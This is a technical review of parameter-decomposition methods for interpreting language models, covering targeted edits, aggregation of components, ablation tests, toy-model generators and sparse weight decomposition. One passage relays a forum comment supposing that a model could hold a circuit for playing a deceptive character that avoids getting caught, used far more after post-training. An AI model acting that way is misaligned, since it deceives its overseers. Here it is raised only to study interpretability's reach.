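The second experiment swapped the completions. Take a subcomponent $U_1V_1^\top$ that is specific to numpy and another, $U_2V_2^\top$, from the same matrix that is specific to pandas. Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be their inner activations on their own prompts. Exchanging their writing directions, and rescaling each by the ratio of the activations, gives

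$$W_{\text{swap}}=W-U_1V_1^\top-U_2V_2^\top+\frac{a_2}{a_1}U_2V_1^\top+\frac{a_1}{a_2}U_1V_2^\top.$$

On the numpy prompt, the new piece reads $a_1$ and writes $a_2U_2$, which the pandas subcomponent used to write on its own prompt. The reverse happens on the pandas prompt. Vigouroux and Sharkey did this with two pairs in the tenth layer. One pair is in an attention matrix, which copies information from the second-to-last token to the last, and the other is in the MLP that follows.

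The edited model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", including in real code. The divergence stayed below 0.1 on most other tokens. The model still predicted "np" and "pd" normally in contexts unrelated to importing.

The swap is better evidence than the erasure. During training, the method repeatedly subtracts subcomponents and checks the output on general text, so a clean erasure is close to what it was optimised to allow. Training never exchanges the subcomponents' writing directions, so the successful swap suggests that the two directions do carry "np" and "pd" in this model. Vigouroux and Sharkey picked these two pairs as promising before running the experiment and tried no others, so they didn't discard any failed attempts.

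They also point out that this was an easy case, because each association is a short, memorised sequence that ends in one particular token. A fact that the model can express in many ways would require more varied target data and probably a more complicated edit.

### The same prompts without a second stream

To test what the non-target stream and separate remainder contributed, Vigouroux and Sharkey ran ordinary parameter decomposition without them on the same two prompts in the same 12-layer model. This naive run reproduced the completions correctly, but subtracting any subcomponent had heavy side effects on general text, even if the subcomponent mattered for only one of the prompts.

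The two prompts alone give an analyst no reason to prefer either decomposition. The difference appears on other text, and it is the clearest evidence from a language model that narrow input data can produce subcomponents that are unsafe to edit. This is consistent with the algebra, since so few inputs leave most of each reading direction unconstrained.

The experiment changes both the second stream and the remainder, so it doesn't measure their separate effects. The second stream must be responsible for most of the improvement in side effects, because a remainder alone would give the method no information about other text. The remainder makes the second stream practical by holding everything the analyst doesn't want to decompose. Vigouroux and Sharkey compared only a sample of the Pile with no second stream, so it is unknown how much a smaller or less varied stream would help.

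### Pretraining data as the standard for side effects

The targeted method reduces the amount of computation that an analyst has to explain, but it still needs pretraining data. The target data determine what the subcomponents must reproduce, and the pretraining data also affect the subcomponents by determining what an edit must leave unchanged.

In the earlier two-by-two example, the first group of inputs left part of a component undetermined, and the best choice for that part depended on which other inputs the analyst added. Here the non-target stream supplies those other inputs, so two analysts who use the same target data but different non-target data could get different components.

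The protection is also limited to what the sample covers. In the 12-layer experiment, the non-target stream contained about 246 million tokens, so a kind of text that makes up one token in a hundred million would have contributed two or three tokens, too few to have much influence. The passages were only 64 tokens long, so training couldn't reveal side effects that depend on a longer context. Vigouroux and Sharkey also measured the side effects of the erasure and the swap on the Pile, so their measurements show that the edits are harmless on text like the non-target stream, but other kinds of text would need a separate test.

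For most deployed models, it is less obvious what the second stream should be. Their developers rarely publish the pretraining data, and they also train the models further on conversations and tasks. In the comments on the forum post by Bushnaq and colleagues, one participant pointed out that this further training can change how often a model uses its circuits. The participant gave the example of a circuit for playing a deceptive character who tries not to get caught, which might be active on one token in 10,000 during pretraining, but far more often afterwards if it had come to drive the model's own behaviour. A sample of pretraining text would activate such a circuit only at its old frequency. Vigouroux and Sharkey avoided the problem by using models trained only on the Pile, which is available and was not followed by further training.

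## Whether decompositions of parts of the data add up

An analyst could explain a whole model by decomposing it on CSS, then German, then arithmetic, and combining the results. This works only if the components found for one kind of input do no harm on the others.

### The condition for adding up

Suppose a decomposition needs the components in a set $S_1$ on input $x_1$ and those in $S_2$ on input $x_2$. Bushnaq and colleagues require that using both sets together leaves each output roughly as it was:

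$$f\Big(x_1\mid\sum_{c\in S_1}P_c\Big)\approx f\Big(x_1\mid\sum_{c\in S_1\cup S_2}P_c\Big),\qquad f\Big(x_2\mid\sum_{c\in S_2}P_c\Big)\approx f\Big(x_2\mid\sum_{c\in S_1\cup S_2}P_c\Big).$$

If this still holds for larger sets, an analyst can start with explanations of single inputs, combine them into an explanation of one behaviour, such as closing brackets, and eventually of the whole model. The condition follows from the requirement that any combination of unneeded components can be removed. On $x_1$, the components needed only on $x_2$ are unneeded, so keeping them while removing all the other unneeded components must not change the output.

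The condition assumes a single list of components. Two separate runs produce two lists, and neither run had any reason to make its components fit the other's. Take the two-by-two identity matrix. A run on the input $(1,0)^\top$ could return the first of these matrices, and a run on $(1,1)^\top$ the second:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&\tfrac12\\\tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}.$$

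Each is correct on its own input. Added together, they map $(1,0)^\top$ to $(1.5,0.5)^\top$ and $(1,1)^\top$ to $(2,1)^\top$, and both results are wrong. A run on both inputs could have found a pair that does add up:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each of these gives zero on the other's input, and their sum is the identity. Separate runs can also find the same component. Adding their lists then counts it twice, so the analyst has to match the lists and keep one copy.

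### One invented component per input

Bushnaq and colleagues describe a worthless decomposition to show why they insist on removal in any combination. For each input, it has a made-up component that produces the right output on that input and is declared important only there. One last component equals the original weights minus all the others, so the components add up to the original weights. The result is a lookup table of the data, which can be built without looking inside the network and is useless for new inputs.

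A network with a single weight is enough to show what goes wrong. Let it multiply its input by 3, and let the data consist of the inputs 1 and 2. The table has a component A with weight 3 for the first input, a component B with weight 3 for the second, and a leftover C with weight $3-6=-3$. On input 1, where the correct output is 3, only A is supposed to matter:

| Components left in | Total weight | Output on input 1 |
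|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 |
| A, B and C | 3 | 3 |
| A and B | 6 | 6 |
| A and C | 0 | 0 |

The lookup table passes if the analyst removes both B and C, but fails if only one is removed. The output stays at 3 under every permitted mask only if B and C also have importance 1. The table then needs all three components on each input, while a single component of weight 3 would produce the same output. With 1,000 inputs, the table would need 1,001 components on each input, so the penalty on importance rules it out.

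### Importance depends on the removals tested

Component B has importance 0 on input 1 if the analyst only removes everything unneeded at once, but importance 1 if the analyst tries every combination of removals. Importance therefore depends on the set of ablations as well as the set of inputs.

Very different sets of connections can each perform a task when everything else is removed at once. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) looked for small sets of connections that are enough for GPT-2 to identify which of two people in a sentence receives something. After finding one set, they searched for another while penalising overlap with the first. The sets contain 1,158 and 1,289 connections and share only 96, where chance would give about 46. With all other connections removed, each set picks the right name on every example. But when they removed only the first set,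 accuracy fell to 46%, although 1,193 connections of the second set were still in place. Either the 96 shared connections are vital, or other connections interfere with the second set when they are switched on.

The choice of removals matters just as much for parameter decomposition. After "The princess lost", the four-layer language model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues kept the subcomponents fixed and looked for a small set that still predicts "her" by pruning the others. When they tested only with each mask set to its predicted importance, six subcomponents were enough. These gave "her" a probability of 0.895, and random masks on the other subcomponents raised it to 0.969, but four steps of a search for damaging masks brought it below 0.0005. When the pruning also included random masks and a search for damaging ones, it kept 150 subcomponents, and damaging masks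 lowered the probability only to 0.443.

The jump from 6 to 150 subcomponents exaggerates the effect of the stricter test, because the penalty on importance was eleven times heavier in the run that kept six. Bushnaq and colleagues also see a sign of unfaithfulness in the fact that sets like the six-part one often do better than the model itself. But the set of 150 has the same fault, since it reaches a probability of 1.000 when the masks equal the importances. Both runs rewarded a high probability for "her" instead of a match with the model. The collapse below 0.0005 is stronger evidence, and it shows that the six subcomponents do not account for the prediction once others are partly active.

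For "The prince lost", the stricter pruning kept 160 subcomponents, 95 of which are also in the princess set at the same position. The two sets together contain 215 subcomponents. If the explanations add up, these should still favour "her" on the princess prompt and "his" on the prince prompt, which would be easy to check.

### How much robustness to ask for

Random masks easily detect the lookup table, but they often miss rare combinations that do great damage. In the full-data decomposition, lengthening the search for such combinations from 20 steps to 320 raised the KL divergence from 0.83 to 40.2. A model that gave every token the same probability would score only about 8, so after 320 steps the masked model confidently predicts the wrong tokens.

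Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a decomposition should not have to withstand every search for a combination of components whose removal changes the output. A network can hold more circuits than it has neurons, and each idle circuit then adds a little interference. Suppose 10,000 idle components each shift an output by 0.01, half of them up and half down. Removing all of them changes nothing, and random masks shift the output by about 0.3, but removing only the 5,000 that push it down shifts it by 50. An analyst would never find that combination by accident, and the signs would be different on another input. Counting all 10,000 components as needed would make the explanation much longer for little gain.

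This is why their search uses the same masks for every text in a batch, much as an analyst removing a model's knowledge of biology would make the same edit for every input.

The argument is sound for a search on a single input, but it doesn't excuse the figure of 40.2, because that search already used shared masks. The batch had 128 texts of 512 tokens, or $m=65{,}536$ positions, and the search had about $n=39{,}000$ values to adjust, one per subcomponent. Suppose that the interference at each position is independent of the rest. A standard result on random matrices then limits the typical shift under shared masks to about

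$$\sqrt3\,\Big(1+\sqrt{n/m}\Big)\approx3.1$$

times the shift under random masks. For a single position the same formula gives a factor of about 340. Small shifts raise the KL divergence by roughly their square, so independent noise could raise it from 0.24, the value under random masks, to a little over 2. The search went past that within 80 steps. The estimate is rough, since real interference is correlated and passes through four layers, but the distance from 2 to 40 suggests that the decomposition has systematic faults.

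Bushnaq and colleagues would accept robustness to only the ablations that analysts are likely to perform. An analyst adding up the explanations for two inputs would keep the subcomponents that either input needs and ablate the rest. They suggest that future searches target sums of the subcomponents needed on other inputs in the same batch, which would test the aggregation condition much more directly than searching for the worst case.

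It is also unclear how much the ablation tests help with other goals. Cao and colleagues found that VPD's ablation loss had mixed effects on VPD in the models they tried, and that adding a random-mask version of the loss to one of their own methods mostly made that method worse. But they measured how interpretable, distinct and editable the components were, and a decomposition could do well on all three without adding up.

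### Joining circuits found separately

Research on circuits has tested unions more directly. A circuit here is a subset of a network's existing weights or connections that performs one task when everything else is removed or held fixed. *Circuit Compositions* (2024) joined circuits for string-editing tasks such as copying and swapping. If at least one of two circuits could do a task, their union generally scored between them (80% in one case). These intermediate scores fail the aggregation condition, which requires each circuit to keep its own performance. Some unions could also do things that neither circuit could do alone.

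In *CircuitTree*, Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026) found the same problem in HuBERT, a speech model. They began with 39 circuits that each detect one vowel or consonant. Simple unions of two vowel circuits did substantially worse than the same circuits run separately. The researchers explain that the larger circuit dominates the union, since some circuits use 2–3% of the weights and others 15–20%, and that a weight one circuit needs can harm another.

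They then rescaled the circuits and merged them one matrix at a time, accepting a merge only if every circuit's score stayed within 0.02 of its original value. The merged system transcribed 64.8% of syllables correctly, against 66.0% for the separate circuits. Accuracy also depended on the order of merging. On the 15 vowels, adding one circuit at a time gave 77.9%, while merging pairs and then pairs of pairs gave 81.8%, close to the 82.3% of the separate circuits.

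These circuits could be joined, but only by checking each step and rejecting the merges that failed. Wei and colleagues cite an earlier pair of GPT-2 circuits, though, whose plain union mostly worked. Parameter decompositions are also harder to join than circuits because two decompositions may divide the same weight differently, whereas two circuits that share a weight share one copy of it.

### Nested prompts

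Vigouroux and Sharkey tested whether targeted decompositions of the four-layer language model add up. They decomposed it on "import numpy as", on "import pandas as", and on both prompts together. Apart from mechanisms of higher rank, the joint run should return the union of the components from the two separate runs.

Of the 77 subcomponents in the joint run, 69 had a strong match in a single-prompt run: 18 in the numpy run only, 19 in the pandas run only, and 32 in both. The other 8 had none. This is a good result for runs trained separately. The second stream of general text probably helped, since the subcomponents in all three runs had to avoid disturbing the same kind of background text.

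However, this test is easy to pass. Both prompts begin with the same token, so some of the 32 shared matches are to be expected. The count also leaves out any subcomponent that appeared in a single-prompt run but not in the joint one. Finally, similar weights don't guarantee that the parts work together. A direct test would combine the two single-prompt lists, keep one copy of each shared subcomponent, and check whether the model still completes both prompts.

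### Agreement between repeated runs

The choice of prompts may not explain all 8 unmatched subcomponents, because two runs on identical data also differ if they start from different random values. For the full-data decomposition, Bushnaq and colleagues compared two such runs by finding the closest match for each direction and averaging the cosine similarities. The average was 0.48 for the writing directions $U$ and just under 0.52 for the reading directions $V$, compared with about 0.13 before training. Vigouroux and Sharkey made the same comparison for the joint run on the two prompts and found strong agreement, especially for the reading directions. The writing directions in the query and key matrices, which determine where the model attends, agreed less.

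Vigouroux and Sharkey print the full-data averages as 0.48 and 0.51 beside their own results, but the two comparisons differ. For their own results, they matched whole subcomponents and then compared the two directions within each pair. The full-data averages treat $U$ and $V$ separately, so the best match for each may come from different subcomponents. For whole rank-one matrices, the full-data agreement was only 0.28. The full-data runs also offered thousands of candidates, and the best match among many candidates is closer by chance. Both differences raise the full-data averages, so they can't explain why the targeted runs agreed better.

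The difficulty of the task can explain why targeted runs agree more across seeds than full-data runs. Two three-token prompts contain few distinct activations, and both targeted runs had to account for the same ones. A full-data run must also find thousands of subcomponents that the model seldom uses, each of which counts as much in the average as a common one. And if narrow data lead one run to merge two mechanisms, every other run may merge them the same way. Agreement between seeds then shows that the data and method reliably produce the same answer, even if it doesn't match the model's own mechanisms.

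### Differences due to data and differences due to method

Vigouroux and Sharkey list five reasons why two decompositions may not match. Only some of them depend on the data:

| Reason for a mismatch | Main source |
|---|---|
| The components produce the right outputs by a computation the model doesn't use | Method |
| Components in different matrices drift together and still fit one another | Method |
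| A mechanism has a rank above one, so only the sum of its pieces is meaningful | Both |
| Narrow data merge separate mechanisms into one component | Data |
| Training stopped before the decomposition had settled | Method |

Drift can occur in the query and key matrices, for example, because attention depends on dot products between the vectors they produce. If a decomposition applies the same rotation to both sets of vectors, every dot product stays the same. Partial removals should expose the rotation, because they combine a rotated query with a key that the remainder has partly restored to its original direction. The lower agreement in these matrices suggests to Vigouroux and Sharkey that some drift still occurs.

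High rank belongs in both rows because the data determine how much of a mechanism appears, and the random start determines how the method splits that portion into pieces. In the five-feature network, targeting one feature recovered only part of the identity matrix. Targeting three recovered all of it, but any two independent pieces with the right sum would have worked.

To isolate the effect of the data, an analyst should therefore first repeat the decomposition on the same inputs and measure how much the two runs disagree. The analyst should then attribute only disagreement beyond that level to a change of inputs. For the nested prompts, this means counting how many of the 77 subcomponents lack a strong match in a second run on both prompts. If the count is also about 8, the test gives no sign that separating the prompts made a difference.

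### Backup mechanisms

Repeated runs can also produce the same incomplete decomposition. When a model has two mechanisms for the same job, the penalty on importance can favour dropping one of them. Suppose each mechanism raises the score of the right answer by 12 among 16 options. One mechanism alone gives that answer a probability of about 0.9999, so dropping the other adds only about 0.00009 to the KL divergence. In the CSS decomposition, the penalty for keeping it would be 0.0003 per use by the end of training.

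Testing every combination of removals doesn't prevent this, because removing the second mechanism doesn't change the output as long as the first is in place. The aggregation condition doesn't prevent it either, because the answer is still right when the second mechanism is switched back on. If a run on one set of inputs keeps the first mechanism and a run on another set keeps the second, the analyst may conclude that the model handles the two sets differently, even though it uses both mechanisms on both sets.

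Vigouroux and Sharkey tried their test for hidden duplicates on a small copying model known to contain them. While training it, they switched off each of its two attention layers 40% of the time, but never both at once, so each layer had to learn the whole task. The decomposition still left many of the duplicates in the remainder.

The same test flagged some subcomponents in the CSS decomposition, and Vigouroux and Sharkey treat this as preliminary evidence that the decomposition misses redundant mechanisms. The test found no clear case in the 12-layer model's decomposition on the numpy and pandas prompts. The edits on those prompts support this result, because removing the prompt-specific subcomponents erased both completions, which a complete backup in the remainder would have preserved. Nobody has tried to erase the whole CSS ability. The 1,638 subcomponents reproduce much of the model's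 behaviour on CSS, but deleting them might leave some of it intact.

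## Synthetic inputs, model-generated text and no inputs at all

Repeated runs can show that a decomposition is stable, but checking whether it is correct requires a known answer. Most known answers come from toy models, where the researcher writes a short program, called the generator, that draws random inputs. The researcher trains the network on these inputs, then runs the decomposition on more inputs of the same kind.

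### The generators behind the toy results

Braun and colleagues used generators that leave most features at zero and occasionally activate a feature with a value drawn uniformly from a fixed range.

| Network | Features | Chance of being active | Value when active | Average number active | Inputs with two or more active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five features, 2 dimensions | 5 | 5% | 0 to 1 | 0.25 | 2% |
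| Forty features, 10 dimensions | 40 | 5% | 0 to 1 | 2 | 60% |
| 100 functions, 50 neurons | 100 | 1% | −1 to 1 | 1 | 26% |
| Four gated functions | 4 | 5% | always 1 | 0.2 | 1% |

The last column assumes that features are active independently, as Braun and colleagues describe for the network with 100 functions. In their SPD work, Bushnaq and colleagues kept the generators for the networks they reused and added a deeper network with 102 functions.

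The "ground truth" in these experiments depends on the generator. The case for the columns of the five-feature matrix rests on each column being idle when its feature is absent, and the same reasoning would give different parts if the generator built its inputs differently. Suppose that each input is a sum of a few directions $d_1,\dots,d_n$, with amounts $s_1,\dots,s_n$ that are mostly zero. Put the directions side by side in an invertible matrix $D$, and let $r_k^\top$ be row $k$ of $D^{-1}$. Then

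$$x=\sum_k s_k d_k,\qquad r_k^\top x=s_k,\qquad W=\sum_k (Wd_k)\,r_k^\top.$$

Each piece's output is proportional to the amount of one direction in the input, and is zero when that amount is zero. If the directions are the coordinate axes, the pieces are the columns of $W$. If $W$ is the two-by-two identity and the directions are $(1,0)^\top$ and $(1,1)^\top$, the formula gives the pair of matrices that a joint run on those two inputs could have found.

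The network with four gated functions is an exception, because Braun and colleagues wrote its weights by hand. It takes a number between 0 and 5 and four control bits, each of which switches on one curve made of sines and cosines. A separate group of ten neurons computes each curve, so the wiring shows the correct division. APD found this division only roughly. It put some weights in the wrong component, and Braun and colleagues call the published run cherry-picked. How the inputs are generated still matters, because if two control bits always came on together, a method would have no basis for separating their curves.

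### Sparse, dense and correlated inputs

Braun and colleagues scored APD's ideal decomposition by its description length, which is $\log_2 C+\alpha\cdot\text{rank}$ bits for each active component, where $C$ is the total number of components. Bushnaq and colleagues later used the same measure for grouping. It can also compare describing the five-feature matrix as five rank-one columns with describing it as a single rank-two component. The table uses $\alpha=1$ and $C=5$ throughout and leaves out interference.

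| Inputs | Five columns | Undivided matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Each feature active 5% of the time, independently | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Each feature active 50% of the time, independently | 8.30 | 4.19 |
| All five active together, 5% of the time | 0.83 | 0.22 |
| Exactly one feature active on every input | 3.32 | 4.32 |

When features are independent, the undivided matrix scores better than the separate columns once each feature is active more than about 13% of the time. The result also depends on whether the features occur together. Every feature is active 5% of the time in both the first and third rows of the table, but the columns score better when the features are independent, while the undivided matrix scores much better when they always occur together.

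Vigouroux and Sharkey varied the generator while keeping the network fixed, by cutting the five-feature network's data down to a single feature. Neither paper on the toy models did this, but Braun and colleagues came close in the network with 100 functions, where they changed the number of components that APD may keep per input. The generator activates one feature per input on average. When APD kept 1.28 components per input, it spread some functions over several components. When it kept 1, it spread out fewer functions, but more components computed two functions at once, because more batches contained more active features than the number of components APD could keep.

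SPD has no such limit, but its penalty on importance has a similar effect. Bushnaq and colleagues found that when the penalty was too heavy, SPD split the output matrix into about one piece per feature, instead of the 50 pieces that always act together, and reproduced the output badly. The effect of a poorly chosen setting can therefore be mistaken for the effect of a change in the data.

### A hundred functions and fifty neurons

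Braun and colleagues designed the network with 100 functions to test decomposition on a model that computes more functions than it has neurons. For each feature $x_i$, the network must output $x_i+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$. A fixed random matrix first turns the 100 features into a vector of 1,000 numbers. A path called the residual stream carries a copy of this vector straight to the output, and 50 neurons add their results to it.

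An obvious strategy is to use one neuron for each of 50 functions and ignore the other 50 functions. An active feature is equally likely to have any value from −1 to 1, so ignoring its ReLU gives an average squared error of $\tfrac16$. Averaged over all 100 features, the error is about 0.083 per active feature. The trained network has an error of about 0.06 and treats all the features about equally, so it seemed to share its neurons among all 100 functions.

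Computation in superposition, in which a network performs many computations on shared neurons, should depend on inputs being sparse. Braun and colleagues suspected from the start that their network depended on sparsity less than it should. They couldn't settle the question, so they chose a separate name, "compressed computation".

Bhagat and colleagues (2025) settled much of it in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*. They traced the advantage to the random matrix. Its 100 directions are only nearly perpendicular, so the copy on the residual stream arrives slightly mixed, with about 3% of each active feature leaking into every other output. The neurons therefore have two jobs, computing the ReLUs and cancelling the leaks. If $M$ is the matrix of corrections, their target is

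$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+Mx.$$

The network's advantage over the obvious strategy comes from the second job. As Bhagat and colleagues made the mixing weaker, the advantage shrank, and without mixing it vanished. To test whether the mixing had only helped training find a good solution, they also trained a network with mixing and then continued its training without it. The error immediately rose to the level of the obvious strategy or above. The directions that the neurons read and write lie mostly in the 50 dimensions where $M$ has its largest eigenvalues, which suggests that the neurons mainly serve the mixing. Bhagat and colleagues haven't fully worked out the algorithm, which is why their title includes the word "probably".

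They also explain the doubt about sparsity. Braun and colleagues had tested each network only at the density it was trained on. Tests across densities show that networks trained with each feature active up to about 5% of the time spread all 100 features over the neurons, while those trained at 20% or more compute about half of the functions with one neuron each and barely compute the rest.

This weakens the network as a test of parameter decomposition. APD and SPD both split the neurons' input matrix into 100 parts, one per feature, but this is weaker evidence that they recovered 100 functions than it seemed. The generator activates the 100 features separately, so the matrix has 100 separately used parts whether the neurons compute ReLUs, cancel leaks or do both. The parts can be correct pieces of the weights without being 100 ReLU mechanisms. A network trained on dense inputs would be a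 useful contrast. If it nearly ignores half of the features, a decomposition should find only about 50 parts that matter, even on a generator that activates all 100.

A network of this size can learn to share its neurons. Removing the residual stream and training on the fourth power of the error instead of the square produces a network that computes all 100 functions about equally well. Each feature activates its own set of five to seven neurons. Higher powers penalize large errors more, so ignoring half of the functions raises the loss too much. This version gives decomposition methods a better target.

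### Calibration data in pruning

Nobody can write a generator that produces everything a language model might read, so analysts use samples of text. Pruning, which shrinks a network by setting many of its weights to zero, has the same problem, and many pruning methods run the model on a small sample, called the calibration set, to decide which weights to remove. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) mentions two such methods, SparseGPT and Wanda. SparseGPT uses approximate second-order information to estimate how removing weights would change the result. Wanda scores each weight by its size and the size of the activations it receives.

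The calibration set can change which weight is kept. For example, a neuron might have a weight of 2 on its first input and a weight of 3 on its second. If both inputs have the same typical size, the weight of 3 scores higher and is kept. If the first input is typically twice as large as the second, the scores are $2\times2=4$ and $3\times1=3$, and the weight of 2 is kept.

Like Wanda, parameter decomposition depends on the choice of text. Wanda ranks existing weights, so new calibration text can change which weights it keeps but not their values. Decomposition also learns its components, so new text can change the components themselves.

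Decomposition can also respond to differences in the data that don't affect a score like Wanda's. One example uses the two-by-two identity matrix and two sets of inputs. In the first set, every input is $(1,1)^\top$. In the second, half of the inputs are $(\sqrt2,0)^\top$ and half are $(0,\sqrt2)^\top$. Each coordinate has a root mean square of 1 in both sets, so each weight gets the same score on both. But a decomposition needs only one rank-one piece on the first set and two on the second. Decomposition could therefore give different results on different kinds of text even if a pruning method gave the same result on all of them.

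### Text written by the model

A model can also generate the text for its own analysis, which would help when its developer hasn't released the pretraining data. If the analyst samples each token with exactly the probability the model assigns to it, each continuation appears in the text about as often as the model predicts. If the model was later trained on conversations, this text would also reflect its current behavior, unlike a sample of its pretraining data.

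If the inputs were generated by a model, the sampling method would help determine their distribution. Analysts often lower the sampling temperature, which makes likely tokens even likelier. A temperature of 0.5 squares each token's probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. If a model gives one token a probability of 1% and another 99%, the rare one appears about once in 10,000 samples instead of once in 100. A mechanism used only to produce the rare token would lose about 99% of its training examples.

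Text sampled at full temperature also underrepresents some inputs. A chat model receives misspelled questions, broken code and pasted documents that it would rarely generate. The mechanisms for handling them would seldom be active on its own text, so the analyst would have to supply such inputs as prompts.

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a model trained on SimpleStories, a set of stories written by a larger language model. Because the decomposed model had itself learned from these generated stories, we can't learn from its decomposition what happens when generated text replaces other training data.

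### Two sparse factors

Sparse Weight Decomposition (SWD; Yan and colleagues, August 2026) needs far less text. It approximates a weight matrix by the product of two matrices that are mostly zeros, $W\approx AB$. Column $i$ of $A$ and row $i$ of $B$ form a unit, which reads a single number from a few inputs and writes it to a few outputs. Like a subcomponent, a unit is a rank-one piece of the matrix, but its reading and writing directions are sparse.

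If $h$ is an activation, written as a row, SWD looks for the factors that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_h\,\lVert hW-hAB\rVert^2\quad\text{with at most } K \text{ nonzero entries in } A \text{ and } B \text{ together}.$$

This formula depends on the calibration text only through the matrix $G=\mathbb{E}[h^\top h]$, which measures how large the activations are in each direction and how their entries vary together. The zero-data variant replaces $G$ with the identity matrix. All directions then count equally, and the method minimises the squared difference between $W$ and $AB$.

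SWD can work with little text partly because it uses the data for less than VPD does. All its units stay switched on for every input, so it has no predictor to train. It also doesn't require that only a few units be needed on each input, although the connections are sparse.

In the five-feature network, this criterion favours a different answer from SPD's. If the pentagon is turned again so that none of the matrix's ten entries is zero, splitting the matrix into two rows takes two units, each with five reading connections and one writing connection, or 12 nonzero numbers. Splitting it into five columns takes five units, each with one reading connection and two writing connections, or 15. Both splits are exact, so calibration data can't distinguish between them, and the row split needs fewer nonzero numbers however rarely the features occur.

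Calibration data sometimes make no difference to SWD. If independent features with values between −1 and 1 enter a matrix directly, and each is active with probability $q$, then $G=\tfrac{q}{3}I$. Changing $q$ only rescales the error, so sparse inputs, dense inputs and no inputs all lead to the same optimum, unlike in parameter decomposition.

### How much text SWD needs

*Sparse Weight Decomposition Checkpoints* lists the published models, which show how much calibration text was enough to replace one MLP matrix. The last column gives the increase in the model's prediction loss.

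| Model | Nonzero numbers, relative to the original matrix | Calibration tokens | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 50% | 16,384 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-2 Small | 25% | 16,384 | 0.0083 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 50% | 1,024 | 0.0012 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 25% | 1,048,576 | 0.0050 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 50% | 2,048 | −0.0004 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 25% | 1,048,576 | −0.0004 |

Yan and colleagues report that SWD matches the accuracy of competing methods with less than 1% of the data they train on. In GPT-2 Small, SWD needed a few thousand tokens, while the competitors needed about a million. However, according to the notes to the *Sparse Weight Decomposition* code, the figure for SWD counts calibration tokens, while the figures for trained methods count every token the optimiser processes, including repeats. SWD does save computation, but it may save less distinct text than these figures suggest.

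The original version of VPD never became accurate enough for the rest of the comparison, so Yan and colleagues used a variant that reproduces the output of the replaced GPT-2 matrix instead of the model's final output. At equal accuracy, SWD explained four test behaviours with far fewer connections than this variant. Counting connections suits SWD, because a VPD subcomponent of the matrix can connect to all 3,072 inputs and all 768 outputs.

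SWD needs more text when it replaces a whole model, because the errors in the separate matrices accumulate. Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small. With 4.2 million calibration tokens, the loss was 3.90. Training the nonzero entries on another 16.4 million tokens lowered it to 3.44. A model trained from scratch with equally sparse weights reached 3.45 after 2.9 billion tokens, so SWD used less than 1% as many tokens.

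### The same matrix without text

Yan and colleagues compared the two variants on one MLP matrix of GPT-2 Small. The zero-data variant stayed closer to the original weights than the calibrated variant at every level of sparsity. With a quarter as many nonzero numbers as the original matrix, the zero-data factors had a relative error of 0.366 in the weights, and the calibrated factors had 0.415.

The calibrated factors nevertheless predicted text better when few connections were available. As in the pruning example, a large weight that receives small activations affects the error in the weights a lot but the output little. When many connections are available, there is room for both the weights that matter to the weight error and those that matter to the output, so the choice matters less.

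Staying close to the weights and staying close to the model's behaviour are therefore different goals, and the variant without text does better only on the first. But because it needs only the current weights, researchers could apply it at every step of a model's training to follow how units form. Yan and colleagues leave this to future work.

The calibrated variant also depends on a choice of text. Yan and colleagues used FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, for every model. They acknowledge that the units can depend on the calibration distribution, the objective, the random start and the number of connections allowed. Removing the text eliminates only the first of these influences, and leaves open whether the decomposition would be canonical.

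### Where data return

SWD can build units without text, but using them to explain a behaviour still requires examples. To explain how a model completes a task, Yan and colleagues run it on training examples and use gradients to estimate how much each unit helps the model favour the right answer over the wrong ones. They keep the highest-scoring units and test them on new examples.

The examples also determine what removing a unit means. Yan and colleagues remove a unit by setting its activation to its average on the training examples, not to zero. If the activation is the same on all of them, removing the unit this way changes nothing, even if the model needs that value. When they repeated the main GPT-2 comparison using zeros instead of averages, SWD still needed fewer connections than the competing methods.

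Researchers also use text to work out what a unit does. For six units in a circuit that compares numbers, Yan and colleagues looked at each unit's 20 strongest activations in 2,048 tokens from Wikipedia. Four of the six seemed to respond to numbers, quantities or measurements. Such a small sample could easily miss a unit's rarer uses.

Weights can also mislead an analyst who reads them without data. The Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's series of interpretability articles, describes "interference weights", which can strongly connect two components that never interact on the data. In a toy model, a weight's effect on the loss predicted whether it belonged to the circuit the network was trained to implement, but measuring that effect requires data.

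Yan and colleagues combine the two kinds of evidence in their study of attention. They used the weights alone to find pairs of query and key units that might interact strongly, then ran the best candidates on prompts. In one attention head of GPT-2 Small, removing a single query unit moved most of the attention to the first token. The average KL divergence between the SWD version with that unit removed and the intact SWD version was 2.50, compared with 0.04 between the intact version and the original model.

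## Whether components describe the network or the data

Text contains many regularities that a network has never learned to use. A method that looks for a sparse description of the network's internal activity may find those regularities, and an analyst may mistake them for steps in the network's computation. Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025), in *Activation Space Interpretability May Be Doomed*, raised this worry about methods that decompose activations. They suggested decomposing the weights as one possible remedy. Bushnaq also helped develop parameter decomposition, which takes this approach.

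### Decomposing activations in isolation

The best-known of these methods is the sparse autoencoder. It learns a list of directions and rebuilds each activation vector from a few of them:

$$x\approx b+\sum_{i=1}^{M}f_i(x)\,d_i.$$

Each item in the list, called a latent, has a direction $d_i$ and a strength $f_i(x)$, which is zero on most inputs. The number of latents $M$, called the dictionary size, is usually much larger than the number of entries in $x$. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty on active latents. A transcoder has the same form but predicts a layer's output from its input. Both methods learn from activations, and their latents don't have to add up to any weight matrix.

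Chughtai and Bushnaq contrast "features of the activations", which give the shortest description of the activations at a layer, with "features of the model", which the network's own computations use. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The data reflect more statistical relationships than a finite network can learn to use.
2. Activations are transformed inputs, so many of the unused relationships survive in them.
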